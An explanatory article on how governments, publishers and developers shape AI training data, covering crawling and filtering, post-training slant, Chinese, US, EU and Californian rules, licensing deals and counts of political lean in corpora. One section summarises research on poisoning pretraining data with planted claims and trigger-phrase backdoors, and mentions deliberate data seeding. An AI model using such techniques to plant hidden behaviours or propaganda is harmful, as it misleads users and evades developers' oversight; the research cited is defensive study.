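# Political and Commercial Influence on the Training Data of AI Systems

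## How training data are gathered and where outside interests enter

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict how a text continues from a very large body of text, called its training corpus. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them about elections, wars, medicines and which car to buy. Most of the training corpus comes from the public web, where governments, newspapers, companies and private people published it for their own reasons. Some governments have banned material that might otherwise have appeared there. Some publishers have closed their sites to the programs that collect text, and the firms that build models keep only a little of what they collect. Political and commercial influence on training data consists of decisions like these, to the extent that they change how a model later answers.

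### From web page to base model

A model can learn from an article that a ministry's press office puts online only if a crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of pages, reaches it. The best-known public web crawl comes from the nonprofit Common Crawl, which lists Google's C4 and Hugging Face's FineWeb among the datasets built from its copies. Hugging Face counted about 2.19 billion pages in the monthly crawl for April 2026. Even so, each crawl copies only part of the web. The crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner states what crawlers may copy, and it tries not to overload servers. Common Crawl notes that the most important sites therefore tend to supply fewer pages than their rank would suggest. According to its own statistics, the data have always leaned towards English.

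Outsiders know the next steps in detail for only a few models, because the large commercial developers do not publish their corpora. One exception is Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released together with its data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe starting from 104 Common Crawl snapshots with 252.6 billion documents, many of them the same page copied at different dates. They extracted the readable text and then applied simple rules, which removed spam and adult sites, very short and very long documents, pages full of symbols, and everything that was not in English. About 15% survived, or 38.8 billion documents. (Had the ministry written in Belarusian, its article would have dropped out here.)

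Deduplication then removed three quarters of what was left. Most of the removed text was exact copies, and the rest was near-copies that differed only in a header or footer. Developers remove duplicates partly to save effort and partly because, as *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) explains, repeated text makes models worse and increases memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce a passage from its corpus nearly word for word. If five hundred newspapers reprint the ministry's article verbatim, thorough deduplication leaves one copy, but if each newspaper rewrites it, all five hundred versions may stay. FineWeb's developers, however, remove duplicates only within each crawl, so an article that stays online for years can appear in the dataset many times. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted 118 million articles from state media in FineWeb and its multilingual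 companion, or 58 million without repeats across crawls.

The last step is the quality filter, a rule or small classifier used to decide which pages are good enough to keep. For Olmo 3, the team trained a classifier to recognise text resembling a set of model explanations and chatbot conversations, then used its scores to sort the pages in each topic into twenty quality tiers. In one illustration, they discard the bottom 40% of a topic and repeat the top 5% seven times. A well-written article from a press office may therefore count for several articles by people who write less well. Web pages made up 76% of the final mix, while Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks together made up 0.04%.

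In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the training program hides the next piece of each text, has the model predict it, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next piece more probable. The procedure does not check whether the text is true. Errors that contradict each other may partly cancel out, but consistent ones are harder to get rid of. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The 86-million-parameter model put 59% of the probability on the correct solution when the errors were random, but only 49%, or about half, when they all followed one false rule. With a different false rule, the model did favor the correct solutions, so the result does not hold for every consistent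 error, and simple mathematics problems are very different from political texts. Still, the result gives some reason to expect that a government message repeated in consistent form will be learned about as readily as a true one.

### Post-training and retrieval

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into one. The developer first trains the model on example questions with good answers. The next step is usually preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to make the model more likely to produce answers like the one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method. Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. The answers may be marked by people following the developer's instructions or by another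 program. A program trained to predict which answers people would choose is called a reward model.

Many chatbots also use retrieval. When a user asks a question, the system searches the web and gives the model the pages it finds along with the question. Because this doesn't require changing the model, a page published in the morning can affect an answer that afternoon. Models are not very good at weighing the sources they retrieve. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models on conflicting claims and found that they sided more often with governments and newspapers than with individuals and social media, but that merely repeating the claim from the less favored source could reverse this. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model consistently followed the more trustworthy of two contradictory sources.

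Suppose a chatbot is asked in Russian which country Crimea belongs to and gives Moscow's answer. Its training corpus may have contained mostly Russian state text on the subject. The corpus may instead have been balanced, but the people who rated answers in post-training preferred this one. Or the system may have looked the question up and found a Russian state news site. The user sees the same answer in each case. An experiment by Li and colleagues shows that the last explanation is plausible. When models were given state media from the countries in a territorial dispute, their answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media they were given, without any additional training.

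To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, researchers compare a base model with the chatbot made from it. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this for seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They described an incident between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's stray military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries and asked which had acted less justifiably, so that a habit of picking the first name would cancel out. The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was close to neutral on China, while the post-trained version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. This is strong evidence that post-training can create a slant by itself, but weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title, because the models were small and, as Bladon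 and Bent concede, a base model may have leanings that don't show when it must choose between two letters.

### Routes of influence

The simplest way to shape a corpus is to stop people from writing. Waight, Yang and colleagues point out in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that when a country bars its media from criticising the government, the training data in its language may also become less critical. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, gives the example of Russia's restrictions on "LGBT propaganda". Their expansion in 2023 effectively made it a crime to express any view at odds with the state's, so Russian pages on the subject lean towards the state's view, whatever Russians think.

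A government can also publish large amounts of text itself or have others print it. Chinese newspapers run articles that the Communist Party's Publicity Department has scripted. Brandon Stewart, who has studied this, told Princeton SPIA in *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) how the same phrases pass through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until they look like part of the general information environment. Companies can fill the web with marketing text in much the same way.

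Censors and propagandists usually aim to influence human readers, not AI systems. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compare the effect of state media control on these systems to deliberate poisoning of training data, but add that it requires no such intent. Data seeding, by contrast, is deliberate by definition, because it means publishing text so that AI systems will learn or retrieve it.

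Publishers affect the training corpus when they block crawlers or sell access to their archives. Their motive is usually money, but the result can be political, because good journalism becomes available only under contract while state media, which want readers more than revenue, can still be copied freely. Li and colleagues report that pages from editorially independent public broadcasters in English crawls have fallen steeply since late 2024, which they attribute to such blocking. Pages from government-controlled outlets have changed far less.

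Developers also influence the data through what they select, sometimes deliberately. The TildeOpen team filtered Russian-language text to reduce state propaganda, and defended the decision in print. But a developer can also skew a corpus without noticing. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examined the kind of quality filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3 by running it on American high school newspapers. Newspapers from cities, better-educated areas and places with expensive houses scored higher. This bias was an unintended result of the texts chosen as examples of good writing.

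Judging answers in post-training can introduce a political slant whether or not anyone intends one. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes regulations that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. A company can comply by marking evasive answers as better. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports a slant that arose without such orders. The researchers trained reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, and removed the explicitly political material they could find. In 11 of 12 cases, the reward models still scored left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones.

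### Reliability, neutrality and slant

An answer is reliable if it is true and includes everything the user needs to judge the matter, and neutral if it does not favour one side. These are different properties. A chatbot can list a government's real achievements but omit the arrests, which makes the answer true but incomplete. It can also mislead while being even-handed, as when it gives a well-established finding and its denial equal space. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, note that pursuing neutrality may mean taking in poorer information, which makes answers less reliable.

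The main claim of Fisher and colleagues is that complete neutrality does not exist. A moderate position is still a political position, and silence tends to help whoever is already stronger. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts his argument that the three cannot all hold at once. A chatbot that gives every party the same number of words is neutral in procedure, but its effect may still be to win votes for a little-known party. Fisher and colleagues conclude, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, that neutrality is a matter of degree.

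If there is no neutral point, researchers can measure slant only against a baseline, such as answers to the same question in another language, another model's answers, public opinion surveys, or expert judgment. Each baseline has problems. Chinese text might be more favourable to China than English text even without state interference. Another model has its own leanings, public opinion is hardly an independent standard where the government controls the newspapers, and expert judgment depends on who chooses the experts. A finding that a chatbot "leans left" or "favours China" therefore means little unless the reader knows the baseline.

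Researchers also need to have the answers rated, often thousands of them, and they increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. LLM judges are cheap, but *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that such judges chose vague and flattering answers more often than human annotators did. Careful researchers therefore compare a sample of the judge's ratings with human ratings.

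### Why small languages and obscure topics are most exposed

In a hypothetical case, a government publishes 100,000 pages of propaganda about a border dispute in a widely spoken language, and the same pages in a language with few speakers. If the training corpus has 200 million pages in the first language and 2 million in the second, the propaganda makes up 0.05% of the first and 5% of the second, a share a hundred times larger.

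But a question about the border draws mainly on text about the border, and propaganda makes up a much larger share of that text. Suppose the large corpus has 900,000 other pages on the dispute. Propaganda is then 100,000 pages in a million, or 10%. If the small corpus has only 25,000 other pages, propaganda is 100,000 in 125,000, or 80%. If a censor then deletes 15,000 of those other pages, the share rises to 91% without the government writing anything more. The share can be just as high for an obscure topic in a large language, because so little else has been written about it. Researchers use the term "data void" for a topic on which unreliable text dominates for lack of anything better.

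The share of state media in training data varies by language and topic. Li and colleagues found that state media supply 0.2% of the Chinese web pages and 1.0% of the Russian ones in the multilingual FineWeb, but 7.8% of the Belarusian and 17.8% of the Uyghur. Not all of these pages are propaganda. Only about three fifths of the Belarusian and Uyghur state media pages came from outlets under government control. State media also supply 7.7% of the Norwegian Nynorsk pages, but none of those came from government-controlled outlets. Waight and colleagues matched 1.64% of the Chinese documents in one training dataset to state-coordinated media, meaning news text the government had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%.

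The effect of planted text on a model depends on more than its share of the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues trained small models on corpora with planted claims. The base models generally shifted further toward the claims as the share grew, but ordinary post-training removed most of the shift in the larger ones. They also expect smaller languages to be easier to saturate. Share seems to be the wrong measure for attacks that plant a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the success of such attacks depended on the number of planted documents, not their percentage.

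### Kinds of evidence

Laws, contracts and company documents show what governments and firms demanded or agreed to, but not whether any answer changed. Counts of the material in public datasets show what a model could have learned. The corpora of commercial models are secret, so researchers use memorisation tests as a partial substitute. Waight and colleagues entered the first ten words of distinctive twenty-word phrases from Chinese state media and checked whether the model supplied the rest. Training experiments test whether such text changes a model's answers by varying the data and holding everything else fixed, usually in models much smaller than those people use. Audits of deployed chatbots record what users get, but seldom show which stage produced it. Case reports document what propagandists and marketers have tried, and trials of remedies test whether filtering or retraining reduces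 a slant and what else the model loses.

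## Laws, government orders and contracts on training data

China has rules on what training data may not contain. The United States government requires the models it buys to meet a political standard but mostly leaves the training data to the seller. The European Union and California require developers to publish a description of their training data, whatever it contains. Publishers sell their text under contracts that outsiders rarely see.

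### China: screening the sources

Seven Chinese central government agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August that year. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to models that a company or university uses only in-house. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bans incitement to subvert the state, separatism, content that harms the nation's image, terrorism, obscenity and false information. Article 7, which covers training data, is much vaguer. It requires providers to use data from lawful sources, respect copyright and personal information, and work to increase the data's "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity", but it does not specify which pages to exclude.

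The State Administration for Market Regulation's national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), does that. It has been in force since 1 November 2025. Its drafters included some of the firms it applies to (Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek) and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

The standard counts each domain name, data supplier or ready-made open dataset as one source. Before collecting from a source, the developer checks a random sample for "illegal and unhealthy information". The developer can check manually or use keyword lists or a classifier. If such information makes up more than 5% of the sample, the developer may not collect from the source. Otherwise, the developer collects the data and samples them again, and may not use the source for training if the share now exceeds 5%. The developer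 then filters individual offending items out of the remaining data.

Suppose a news site has 200,000 articles and the developer samples 1,000 of them (the standard sets no sample size for this step). If 60 are objectionable, the share is 6% and the developer has to exclude the whole site, including some 188,000 unobjectionable articles. If 40 are objectionable, the site stays, and the filter should remove the 8,000 or so offending articles, as far as it can recognise them. The offending text is supposed to be removed in both cases, so the threshold determines whether the site's other articles, such as football reports and recipes, are removed too. A foreign newspaper that is harshly critical of Beijing could well pass, since most of any newspaper is about other subjects, while a small site devoted to human rights in China almost certainly could not.

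The standard counts 29 types of content as illegal and unhealthy. Eight are violations of socialist core values and largely repeat the list in the Interim Measures. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy and reputation. A site full of pirated novels therefore fails the 5% test just as a dissident's blog does, so the rate at which developers reject sources would not by itself measure political censorship. But the political items are very broad. The list does not explain, for example, what harms the national image, so a cautious developer has reason to exclude more than the authorities would require.

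A companion standard covers the data for pretraining and later training. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the draft as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024). According to CSET's introduction, "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China. China finalised the standard in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy of the final text when it published the translation.

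Some requirements concern the balance of sources instead of their content. Developers must use several sources for each language. If they use foreign text, which here includes text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, they must combine it "reasonably" with domestic text, though the standard gives no ratio. They must also obey robots.txt, and they may use purchased data only if the seller vouches for the data's source, quality and safety.

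An assessor then checks the result. People examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each kind of data, such as text or images, and 96% of these must be acceptable. An automated check covers at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of what it covers must be acceptable.

### China: testing the answers and registering the service

The same standard sets a test for the finished model. The assessor asks it at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. Two other question banks test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in one and no more than 5% of those in the other, which includes questions about China's system, history and "heroic martyrs".

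A developer therefore has to make the model give acceptable answers on at least some sensitive subjects, because a model that stays silent about China would not comply. Deleting pages from the corpus is an unreliable way to get such answers. Post-training is the obvious alternative, and the standard regulates that too. People who label training examples must pass an assessment that covers the relevant laws, and a reviewer must approve every example meant to make the model's answers safer.

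Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires registration for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase that could cover almost any popular chatbot. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm under earlier rules for recommendation systems. According to AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, a translation of the document on which the 2025 standard builds, the provider tests its data and model against the safety requirements and submits the report when it files. Inspectors can later demand an explanation of where the training data came from and how people labelled them. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model (for instance by further training) and report the incident. Penalties range from a warning to suspension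 of the service.

It is less clear than the percentages suggest how strictly these requirements bind a developer. The catalogue entry for the standard, officially numbered *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), classes it as "recommended". A firm that needs to file still has good reason to follow it, because the standard's introduction lists filing as one of its uses. However, according to a note in CSET's translation of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers and the speed at which they release new models.

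The newer proposals also address what training data should include. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. GMT8 Press reported in *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) that the draft would have developers use datasets that conform to core socialist values and embody traditional Chinese culture. A developer could fail to comply with such a rule even if its corpus contained no forbidden text.

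### The United States: conditions on what the government buys

President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on 23 July 2025. It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies how to apply it that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets out the order's two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into the outputs.

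The order's neutrality principle has an exception for judgments that the user asks for or can readily see. Under that wording, an agency could buy a model with a political leaning as long as users could readily see the leaning.

Both principles concern a model's answers, and the memorandum doesn't specify any text that a corpus must include or leave out. It covers training only through the questions that agencies put to vendors. Every agency must ask for the model's acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model or data card, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more assurance may ask what the developer did in pretraining and post-training that affects factual accuracy, and whether any training took place abroad. It may also ask about changes made to comply with regulations from any government other than the federal government.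 If asked, a vendor would have to disclose adjustments made for the Chinese standard, and apparently also those made for a European or Californian law. Vought advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as the model's parameters.

New contracts must contain these terms, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending a contract. If a vendor breaks the principles and refuses to correct the problem, the agency can terminate the contract. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to follow it there too. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the memorandum as in force until 11 December 2027.

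Hickok (2026) argues in the online journal *Lawfare* that the memorandum is too weak to achieve its stated aims, because vendors may evaluate themselves and existing contracts get little scrutiny. The memorandum's text supports the first criticism, since a vendor may submit results from its own bias tests, using questions and a baseline it chose.

Vought argues that agencies need reliable outputs, free from "harmful ideological biases or social agendas". The policy's light touch also has some merit, since a government that inspected training corpora for ideology would itself become a political influence on them. The harder problem is who decides what counts as ideology. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma, but Vought omits the example when he restates the sentence. If complete neutrality is impossible, as Fisher and colleagues argue, an agency has to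 apply the principle from some political standpoint, and a vendor may guess at that standpoint when it trains its next model. The order and memorandum do not show whether any vendor has done so.

### The European Union: a public summary

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Act does not specify what the training data should contain. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

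Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model was trained on the website of a particular state news agency. The form requires the developer to list the top 10% of the domains it crawled, ranked by amount of content (small companies may list fewer). If the developer crawled a million domains, it would have to list 100,000, and a large news agency would very probably be among them. But the list need not give sizes, so the researcher may not be able to tell whether the agency supplied 3% of the text or 0.01%.

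If the developer took the agency's articles from Common Crawl, the researcher learns less. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset on the form, so the developer names it and describes in general terms how it chose any part it used, but does not list domains. Common Crawl's contents can be looked up, but they are a poor guide to what a developer kept after filtering. The developer also describes its measures to remove illegal content, but the form expressly excludes selection meant to make the model more capable, so the developer could leave out a quality filter that favours the polished prose of press offices.

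Developers report the total amount of text only as one of three ranges, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They need not disclose the mix of sources or what a chatbot looks up when it answers, although the Commission acknowledges that the material it looks up may influence the output significantly. Most of these gaps exist to protect trade secrets. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell copyright holders on request whether they scraped a given site.

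Few developers had published a summary of their training content by early 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, drew up 242 measures for judging the summaries and had found five summaries by 12 January. None came from a major developer, even though many of the large companies had released updated models since the form came out. The AI Office could not yet fine anyone at that date, so the count is weak evidence of how developers behave under enforcement.

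### California: AB 2013 and the xAI lawsuit

California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish documentation of their training data since 1 January 2026. It covers systems released since 2022, including free ones. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics that the documentation must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether and why it cleaned them. As written, the law asks for more information about ownership and licensing than the European form does. But it calls for a "high-level summary", and developers have relied on that wording to keep their disclosures general.

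OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. According to the summary, OpenAI uses public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data generated by AI models. The datasets contain "trillions of tokens", and collection began in about 2018. The summary names no dataset, publisher, country or language, so readers can't use it to determine how much of the Chinese text, if any, came from state newspapers.

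Anthropic's first disclosure was similarly broad, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to follow these examples, since many had apparently waited to see what the leading companies would publish.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and the AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025 over the state's training data disclosure law. In a motion quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the company called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It argues that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, is too vague, and takes its property by forcing it to disclose trade secrets. It also says that even a partial account of its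 sources could show rivals which data to collect.

California replies that the summaries are factual product information, like other disclosures that companies must make to consumers, and that xAI has not identified any secret it would have to reveal. The state also argues that the information helps people judge where a system's biases might come from. That is a sound reason for a disclosure law, but the summaries serve this purpose less well than the statute's text does. No one could trace a bias to its source with OpenAI's five paragraphs. Allowing vaguer summaries weakens the trade-secret claim but also gives the public less information.

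On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Popular AI reports that the Ninth Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The duty to disclose remains in force in the meantime. Lawyers quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine other transparency laws.

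### Licences to train and licences to display

A publisher that blocks crawlers can still sell a developer different rights to its text. A training licence lets the developer put articles into the training corpus, while a display licence lets a chatbot retrieve articles when it answers and show summaries, quotations or links. A training licence can influence a model for longer, because what the model has learned from an article stays in its parameters after the contract ends, whereas a chatbot can stop displaying a newspaper overnight.

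In 2023, the Associated Press news agency agreed to give OpenAI part of its text archive. Later that year, the German publisher Axel Springer agreed to let OpenAI train on its articles and show summaries of them in ChatGPT. The Washington Post's 2025 agreement with OpenAI lets ChatGPT summarize, quote and link to the newspaper's articles. The forum site Reddit agreed in 2024 to give Google access to its users' posts, including for training.

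Developers also cite these contracts in political arguments. In December 2025 Mark Gray, a lawyer for OpenAI, urged California legislators not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in a training dataset. As Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025), he cited the Associated Press contract and OpenAI's efforts to display more news excerpts as signs that the industry was already cooperating with copyright holders.

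Little is known about how much such deals change a model's sources. Outsiders can't tell from a licence how much of the archive survived filtering, or how often the developer repeated it in training. Some of the same articles may have reached the corpus anyway, through copies on other sites. On the European form for public summaries, a developer states only whether it has commercial licences and for what kind of data, such as text or video. The Commission reasons that the copyright holders already know the details because they are parties to the contracts, but the chatbot's users don't have that information.

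### From a rule to a model

Even a court may struggle to establish what a training corpus contains. Defending a copyright case, Meta identified nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, that it had used for training. The judge told Meta's lawyer that the likelihood of there being only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

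Even a complete and honest record would not explain a model's answers. Chinese models refuse political questions more often than foreign ones do, and the 5% rule is only one possible cause. The standard also calls for labelled examples in post-training, and for keyword lists or classifiers that check what users type. Any of these measures could produce a refusal, and a developer that follows the standard uses all of them.

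A corpus can pass the inspection and still contain forbidden material. The manual check allows 4% of the sampled items to be objectionable, or 160 out of 4,000. In a corpus of a billion documents, the same share would be 40 million. Finding out whether a model learned anything from them requires testing the model itself.

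## Counts of what training datasets contain and lack

A few developers publish a model's entire training corpus, which has let researchers count left-wing and right-wing documents, pages from state media, and texts in different languages and dialects. Researchers have also measured what is missing because publishers blocked crawlers or filters discarded pages.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning documents

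Several studies have found that chatbots give left-of-centre answers to political questions. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for the same tilt in the training data. They picked three model families whose corpora are public and do not overlap. Olmo 3 was trained first on Dolma 3, a broad web corpus, and then on Dolmino 3, which is smaller and more strictly filtered. Falcon 2 was trained on RefinedWeb, and Pythia, an older research model, was trained on The Pile. For Olmo 3, they could also examine two post-training datasets, one of example answers and one of answer pairs for preference optimisation.

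Classifying terabytes of text would be too expensive, so the researchers drew random samples, excluding code, mathematics and anything not in English. Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. The researchers instructed the models to consider a text's vocabulary ("death tax" or "estate tax"), the policies it supports and what it omits, and equated left and right with the Democratic and Republican sides of American politics. If one model chose left or right and the other chose neutral, the document received the left or right label. If one chose left and the other right, the researchers used Gemma's label.

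| Dataset | Used for | Documents | Left | Right | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
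| Answer pairs | Olmo 3, post-training | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six datasets. The post-training sets contain a smaller share of political documents than the pretraining corpora (about 2.5% against 5.4%), but the imbalance between left and right is larger. Stereotypes, discrimination and respectful treatment are among the most common topics in the political part of the example answers. Developers include such material to stop chatbots from insulting people, and a classifier that sorts documents along American party lines may well label it left-leaning.

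The published ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents in Dolma 3, 1.77, is too low because the classifier misses a larger share of the left-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues tested it on 2,923 American news articles that people had already labelled. It identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and it tended to label the ones it missed as neutral. If it missed the same proportions in Dolma 3, the true shares would be about 6.5% left-leaning and 2.9% right-leaning, a ratio of 2.25. In a second test, on 145 documents from an Olmo corpus, it identified 81% of the left-leaning and 89% of the right-leaning documents, which would put the ratio at about 1.9.

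Neutral documents misclassified as political could distort the result in either direction. The classifier labeled 14% of the neutral news articles left- or right-leaning. About 94% of Dolma 3 is neutral, and most of those documents have nothing to do with politics (programming exercises, match reports, forum chat), so mistakes should be much rarer there. But if the classifier wrongly labeled even 1% of them left-leaning, those errors would make up about a quarter of all the documents it labeled left-leaning. The second test included no neutral documents, so it can't rule this out.

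Ceron and colleagues also offer a check that they describe as classifier-free, but it adds little evidence. They took 94 popular American news sites, labelled each by whether more of its articles leaned left or right, and counted documents from these sites in the three corpora that record web addresses. Left-leaning sites supplied between 80% and 86% of the documents. But 74 of the 94 sites (79%) were left-leaning, so their share would be about 79% if left- and right-leaning sites supplied the same number of documents on average. The check also covers only documents that the classifier had already labelled as left- or right-leaning.

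The excess of left-leaning text is probably real, but its size is uncertain and depends on an American definition of the political centre. Equal amounts of left- and right-leaning text would not make a corpus neutral, and Ceron and colleagues do not argue for such a balance.

### The correlation between data and answers

The second part of the study compares the opinions in the data with those of the models. Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare on at least three days a week. Each statement relates to one or more of eight policies: a larger welfare state, environmental protection, a liberal society, an open foreign policy, free-market economics, law and order, fiscal restraint and restrictive migration. They gave each model every statement in six wordings with twelve sets of instructions, and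 repeated each combination thirty times, for 2,160 answers per statement. A model that always supports a policy scores 1, one that always opposes it scores −1, and one that answers inconsistently scores about 0.

Another language model judged whether documents in the training data supported or opposed each policy. If S documents support it and O oppose it, the score is (S − O)/(S + O). In RefinedWeb, 658 documents supported a larger welfare state and 310 opposed it, so the score is 348/968, or 0.36.

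Each model's eight scores can be compared with the eight scores of its training data. The correlation coefficient is 1 if the eight points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if they show no linear trend. It averaged 0.88 over seven pairings of a model with a dataset. The five correlations for Olmo 3 ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, and the one for Falcon 2 was 0.88. The correlation for Pythia, which often gave no usable answer, was 0.66, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with only eight points.

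This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The left supports four of the eight policies and opposes the other four, so a model and a dataset that both lean left will both score high on the first four and low on the rest. That is enough to produce a high correlation. A hypothetical model that took the left's side on all eight policies with equal strength would have a correlation of 0.91 with the published counts for RefinedWeb, higher than Falcon 2's. The coefficient therefore mostly reflects the left lean that the data and the models share. They also agree in some finer detail, since law and order drew the weakest opinions in most of the datasets and most of the models.

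The corpora are too alike for a comparison of the three model families to show whether a model's stances match its own corpus in particular. The stance scores of the four pretraining corpora correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, and those of RefinedWeb and The Pile at 0.997. Falcon 2 would therefore match The Pile, which it was not trained on, about as well as it matches RefinedWeb. The similarity between the corpora suggests that the developers' different filters largely preserved the direction of political opinion in English web text, though they did change its strength on foreign policy and economics.

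A base model learns only from its corpus, so any political leaning it has must come from there. The correlation does not show which feature of the corpus is responsible. It might be the number of documents on each side, a few sources that recur often, or the kinds of argument common in well-edited prose. The coefficient also does not measure how much a model would change if its developer removed half of the left-leaning documents, since it would be the same if every opinion in the model were twice as strong. Researchers can only find that out by training on altered data.

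The base version of Olmo 3 already leaned in the same directions as the finished chatbot, but more weakly. By contrast, Bladon and Bent found that post-training created Qwen's slant on China. The two results are compatible, since a developer may have strong reasons to train a model on one subject but not another.

### News sites that bar crawlers

Missing text can also skew a corpus. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which mainly covers English-language outlets. They checked each site's robots.txt file for 63 crawlers and other programs connected with AI. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one of these programs from the entire site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites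 listed an average of 15.5 AI programs, while misinformation sites listed fewer than one.

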